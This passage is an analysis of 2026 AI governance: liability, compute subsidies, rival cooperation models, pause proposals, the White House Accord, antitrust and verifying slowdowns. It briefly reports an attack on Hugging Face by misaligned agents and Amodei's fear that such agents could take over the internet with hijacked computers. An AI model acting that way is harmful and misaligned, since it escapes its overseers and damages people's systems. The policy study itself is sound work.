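Amodei proposed in November 2026 that the United States should use both liability and safety laws. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. He says new safety laws shouldn't replace or weaken this liability, and obeying them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He also rejects the view that liability alone would make AI safe.

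Another approach would be to offer developers some protection from lawsuits if they accept strict outside oversight. This might persuade them to join, and it would make their legal obligations clearer. But a developer could pass every required audit and then find a serious flaw that the auditors missed. With full legal protection, it could launch anyway and leave victims to bear the losses. Under Amodei's proposal, it would have a financial reason to fix the flaw first.

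Amodei's version still leaves some costs with the victims because it is based on fault. If a developer takes reasonable care and its AI causes harm anyway, the developer doesn't have to pay. Strict liability would make the developer pay whether or not it took reasonable care, which would give it a reason to look for precautions beyond what a court would call reasonable. Strict liability could also discourage useful products whose risks are small but hard to eliminate.

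Neither kind of liability works well when the harm exceeds what the company responsible can pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $500 billion, and its system has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. A precaution that costs $20 billion would halve the risk. It would save the public $50 billion on average but reduce the developer's expected payments by only $2.5 billion, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large accidents, but no insurer can pay for human extinction. These limits are the best reason to regulate developers before a launch as well as sue them afterward.

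### When subsidies make AI less safe

A government could pay for safety instead of charging developers for the risks they create. But if it just makes computing power cheaper for a developer, the developer can use it to make its AI more capable. Jensen and colleagues studied this problem with a model in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms every developer.

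Cheaper computing can make AI safer or less safe. Safety grows with the computing devoted to it, with exponent α, and performance grows with the computing devoted to it, with exponent β. A third number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes AI less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples the computing power it uses for safety and for performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 93%. If θ is 2, its chance falls to about 82%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added danger from a more powerful system.

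Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for the most careful developer often helps if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If it believes safety is only somewhat harder, the subsidy can make things worse, because the rival falls behind and cuts its own precautions to catch up, and the subsidized developer may not do enough extra safety work to compensate. The finding that the subsidy often helps holds only when the winner alone can cause a disaster, not when every developer's system adds its own risk.

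An enormous subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely in the model. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can stop worrying about performance and spend freely on safety. But this assumes that the developer gains nothing from greater performance once it is sure to win, and that it would lose something in a disaster. A real developer might keep going fast because it wants the technology sooner. The government would also have created a very powerful monopoly. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical examples, so the patterns are not proven to hold in general.

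These results are a good reason to be cautious about giving Anthropic or any other frontier company cheap chips because it seems a little safer than its competitors. Funding researchers outside the race avoids much of this problem. Jensen and colleagues note that their worry about competition wouldn't apply to someone who cared only about safety. A government could also offer a company cheaper computing power on condition that it met a specific safety requirement, but the government would have to check that the company hadn't moved its own money from safety to performance.

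### How much are they spending?

Global spending on AI safety is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what to count. Screening customers' requests for dangerous material and training models on human preferences can make AI safer, but they are also part of selling a product. A company that counts them will report a far larger safety budget than one that counts only research on controlling future systems.

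The 5% of computing power that goes to safety research in Gan's model is an assumption, not an estimate of what any real lab spends. Known commitments, such as the $200 million or more of public money for LawZero and Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, don't show what share of AI spending goes to safety.

More money would probably help, but not in proportion. Gan assumes that when a lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, half of what it learns about safety would have come without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Under this assumption, a lab that quadrupled its share to 20% would learn only 1.5 times as fast. The true gain could be larger or smaller, and it also depends on whether there are enough good researchers to use the computing power.

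Governments could require frontier developers to report their safety spending in a common format, with separate figures for protecting current products, checking that the next system is safe, and producing research that others can use. Developers should also report staff time and computing power separately, since a company can assign many people to safety and still give them too few chips to test large systems. The figure for shared research matters most in judging who is doing a fair share, because a company can have a large safety budget and still contribute almost nothing its rivals can use.

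## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

A developer that delays a launch to finish its safety work may lose its lead. If its rivals delay for just as long, it can do the work and keep its place. In the worked example, a developer with an 80% chance of losing the race if it waited did better to launch immediately, which gave a 0.40 chance of a good outcome rather than 0.34. If its rival agrees to wait too, and this lowers the developer's chance of losing to 50%, waiting gives a 0.55 chance of a good outcome. Suppose the rival also spends the time on safety, so that a win by the rival has a 0.6 chance of a good outcome instead of 0.2. The overall chance then rises to 0.75.

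Each side still has to believe that the other will keep its word. Several leaders of rival AI companies said in 2026 that they wanted a slower pace, but by early December they had no agreement that limited anyone's speed.

### When is it worth trusting a rival?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the problem as a game between two companies. The three researchers were then at OpenAI. Each company can cooperate, by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or defect, by letting it fall below that level. A company's payoff is:

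- a if both cooperate;
- b if it cooperates and its rival defects;
- c if it defects and its rival cooperates;
- d if both defect.

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and her co-authors draw five conditions for cooperation from this formula. The first is high trust, meaning a high p. The other four concern the payoffs. To see how much each can matter, take made-up payoffs of 8, 0, 6 and 3 for a, b, c and d, and improve one at a time by two units:

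| Condition | Change | How sure the company must be that its rival will cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 60% |
| Shared upside: mutual care is worth more | a rises to 10 | 43% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | b rises to 2 | 33% |
| Low advantage: exploiting a careful rival gains less | c falls to 4 | 43% |
| Shared downside: mutual carelessness is worse | d falls to 1 | 33% |

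Trust isn't always enough to make rivals cooperate. If a company's payoff were 10 for exploiting a careful rival and 8 when both were careful, it would defect even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate. To get cooperation, someone would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining defectors.

Askell and colleagues point out that when one company shows more trust in another, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that losses of trust spread in the same way.

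### Two countries and four situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence. Most of the researchers are at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

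Each country either pauses or races. If a racing country wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. A pausing country that wins has no such risk. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, the catastrophe gives both countries −C. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, especially if its rival pauses.

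The model has four possible situations:

- In **Safe Harmony**, both countries pause.
- In **Trust**, each does what it expects the other to do, so they may both pause or both race.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- In **Preemption**, both race.

The next table uses the researchers' formulas to show which values of C produce each situation in a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty about what it takes to win.

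| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

For evenly matched countries, a joint pause can hold if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad as winning is good. Between those figures, both countries would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither would pause without some assurance that the other would too.

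A joint pause is easier to sustain if the loser still benefits from the technology. If W falls to 0.7, the two figures for evenly matched countries drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the second figure even more, from 8.9 to 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the model seems to predict a pause. But a government may not believe the risk is 15%. If it thought racing brought the same gain in speed with only a 1% risk, the two figures for evenly matched countries would be about 38 and 171. Disagreement about the likelihood of a catastrophe therefore matters at least as much as disagreement about its severity.

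Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the spread of government AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of concern but weak evidence that governments would give up a lead. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results.

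In the model, each country also makes only one choice, and the race ends as soon as someone wins. A real pause would have to hold for months while each side was unsure whether the other was keeping to it.

### The proposals of June and July

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Otherwise, the least cautious developers could use the time to catch up. The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

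Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This is weaker than a promise, and nobody has yet built a system to verify a slowdown or pause. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a dangerous technology, but added that such arrangements took decades to build.

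*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

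John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. This could matter a great deal in the Trust situation, where two developers may both want to slow down and each wrongly believe the other doesn't. But the signatories made no promises on behalf of their employers, so the statement is better evidence of what researchers want than of what companies will do.

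Altman also said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new capabilities, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

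He proposed three steps, which he said developers and governments didn't have to take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
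3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need partners. Amodei considers the first step the key to verifying everything else, and compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

His main American rivals quickly agreed in general terms. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right," and repeated his earlier proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward," according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate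 a slowdown if the risks became severe.

President Trump was much less receptive. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States couldn't let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* recounts that his administration had previously argued international AI governance would hobble the country against China. In private, officials admitted they couldn't leave AI entirely alone, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July.

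In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't commit either to slowing down.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

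- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called it only "a start." The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could comply fully while doubling its pace.

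The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might later become law. For now, there is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company's auditor could therefore approve a system that another's would fail.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI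 Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

Other industries have had mixed results from policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. They suggest the nuclear program may work better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. So far, the accord is closer to the chemical industry's program, because it lets the task force ask about progress but not punish a company that makes none.

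### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would bind every frontier developer in the United States, including those that hadn't signed anything. He wants it to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people. His fifth principle is to pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

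He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He also wants a federal law that lets states set stricter rules in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. Otherwise, Congress could pass a weak law that prevents California or New York from passing a stronger one.

The proposals of 2026 differ in what they ask for, but none yet obliges a developer to slow down:

| Measure | What is binding | Who verifies it | What happens if a party defects |
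|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer to join a pause | Nothing | Nobody yet | Anthropic is free to continue |
| The employees' statement | Nothing; it is a request to the government | Nobody | Nothing to break |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company's own promises and contracts | The evaluators | They can report it, within their terms of access |
| Coordination among democracies | Nothing yet | Embedded evaluators, in Amodei's plan | Not settled |
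| Coordination with China | Nothing on speed | No system yet | Not settled |
| The White House Accord and its deadlines | Nothing legally | Each company's auditor and board committee | Embarrassment, but no penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law | Everything in it, if Congress passes it | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whatever penalties Congress sets |

Those penalties would have to be large. Suppose a company could earn $10 billion by secretly speeding up, and evaluators had a 60% chance of catching it in time to take that money away. The fine would have to exceed about $6.7 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance of being caught were 90%, a fine of about $1.1 billion would be enough. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

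### Would an agreement be legal?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to raise prices or limit what they produce. A joint slowdown would be an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly, so a court might treat it the same way. After Anthropic's June report, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

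Competitors who agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

Amodei asked for antitrust waivers in September. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption or new legislation, The Indian Express reports in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* They may both be right, because Altman was talking about shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety. Companies have a much stronger case for agreeing on how to test a model than on how quickly to build the next one. Askell and her co-authors also stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research.

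The antitrust problem mostly disappears if Congress sets the pace of AI development, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. An antitrust waiver would be quicker to use but easier to abuse. Customers could pay more for older models, so a waiver should cover only what safety requires and let the government see what the companies agree to.

### Could outsiders tell who was slowing down?

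Rivals that agree to slow down need a way to measure how fast each is developing AI. Release dates are easy to see, but they don't show what a developer is already using internally. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, since outsiders can test only the models a company lets them use.

Computing power looks more promising to monitor because frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, and it is hard to tell from outside a data center which they are doing. Anthropic distinguishes detecting that someone is still training from verifying that everyone has stopped. It thinks even detection, the lower standard, is much harder for AI than for technologies covered by arms control.

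Better methods also weaken a limit on computing power. If they let developers get twice as much from each chip every year, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of four times as much computing after two years. AI may speed up these improvements. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model tries to make the code that trains a small AI run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that these aren't real-world training speedups, but the trend suggests that regulators would have to keep lowering any limit.

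Embedded evaluators are the best available way to verify an agreement among companies within the United States. They could see training plans, internal models and how a company divides its chips, none of which is visible from outside. OpenAI's first agreements gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised, so they may not be able to do this yet. China and the United States also seem unlikely to let each other's evaluators work inside their companies. An agreement between the two countries would probably have to start with things each could check from a distance, such as the construction of very large data centers.

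### What about developers outside the deal?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September but didn't sign the accord. No Chinese company signed it either. If the leading companies slow down, developers outside the accord can catch up.

If the leaders slow down while an outsider continues at full speed, the extra time they gain for safety work before it catches up equals their original lead, however much they slow down. Suppose they are three months ahead and slow to half speed. The outsider catches up after six months. The leaders make only three months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained three months for safety work. If they had stopped completely, the outsider would have caught up after three months, and they would again have gained three.

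Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that America leads China by only 6 to 12 months. On these figures, if only American companies slowed down, they would gain at most a year before a Chinese company caught up. This is a good reason to take his third step seriously now, before the others are finished.

The estimate may be too pessimistic. Followers learn from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if they had less to copy. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think the United States' lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also wants the country to maintain its controls on chip exports, which could make the lead last longer. But China may be less willing to join a slowdown with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

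Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) points out that no company can monitor, restrict or recall open-weight models after release. This makes defection harder to undo, so an agreement that covered open-weight developers would have to apply before they published their models.

### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

Critics often say that large AI companies call for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web says this motive is unproven, but that the accusation follows every such letter. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg worry that a small group of gatekeepers could control AI, and Nadella made a similar point while supporting independent evaluators.

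The companies could clearly benefit. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, today's leaders would stay in front for longer. Detailed audits would also be a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google.

But a slowdown that binds only the leaders has the opposite effect, because it uses up their lead. OpenAI paused training of Astra for a little more than two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, while their rivals were free to continue. It is hard to see how these delays strengthened either company's position. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI also signed the employees' statement, and they had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic.

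Whether a rule protects the leaders therefore depends on which developers it restricts. A speed limit that applied only to developers whose models had reached a certain level of capability would leave the others free to catch up, so it would be hard to describe as locking in a lead. It would also let more companies reach the frontier, and the government would have to inspect all of them.
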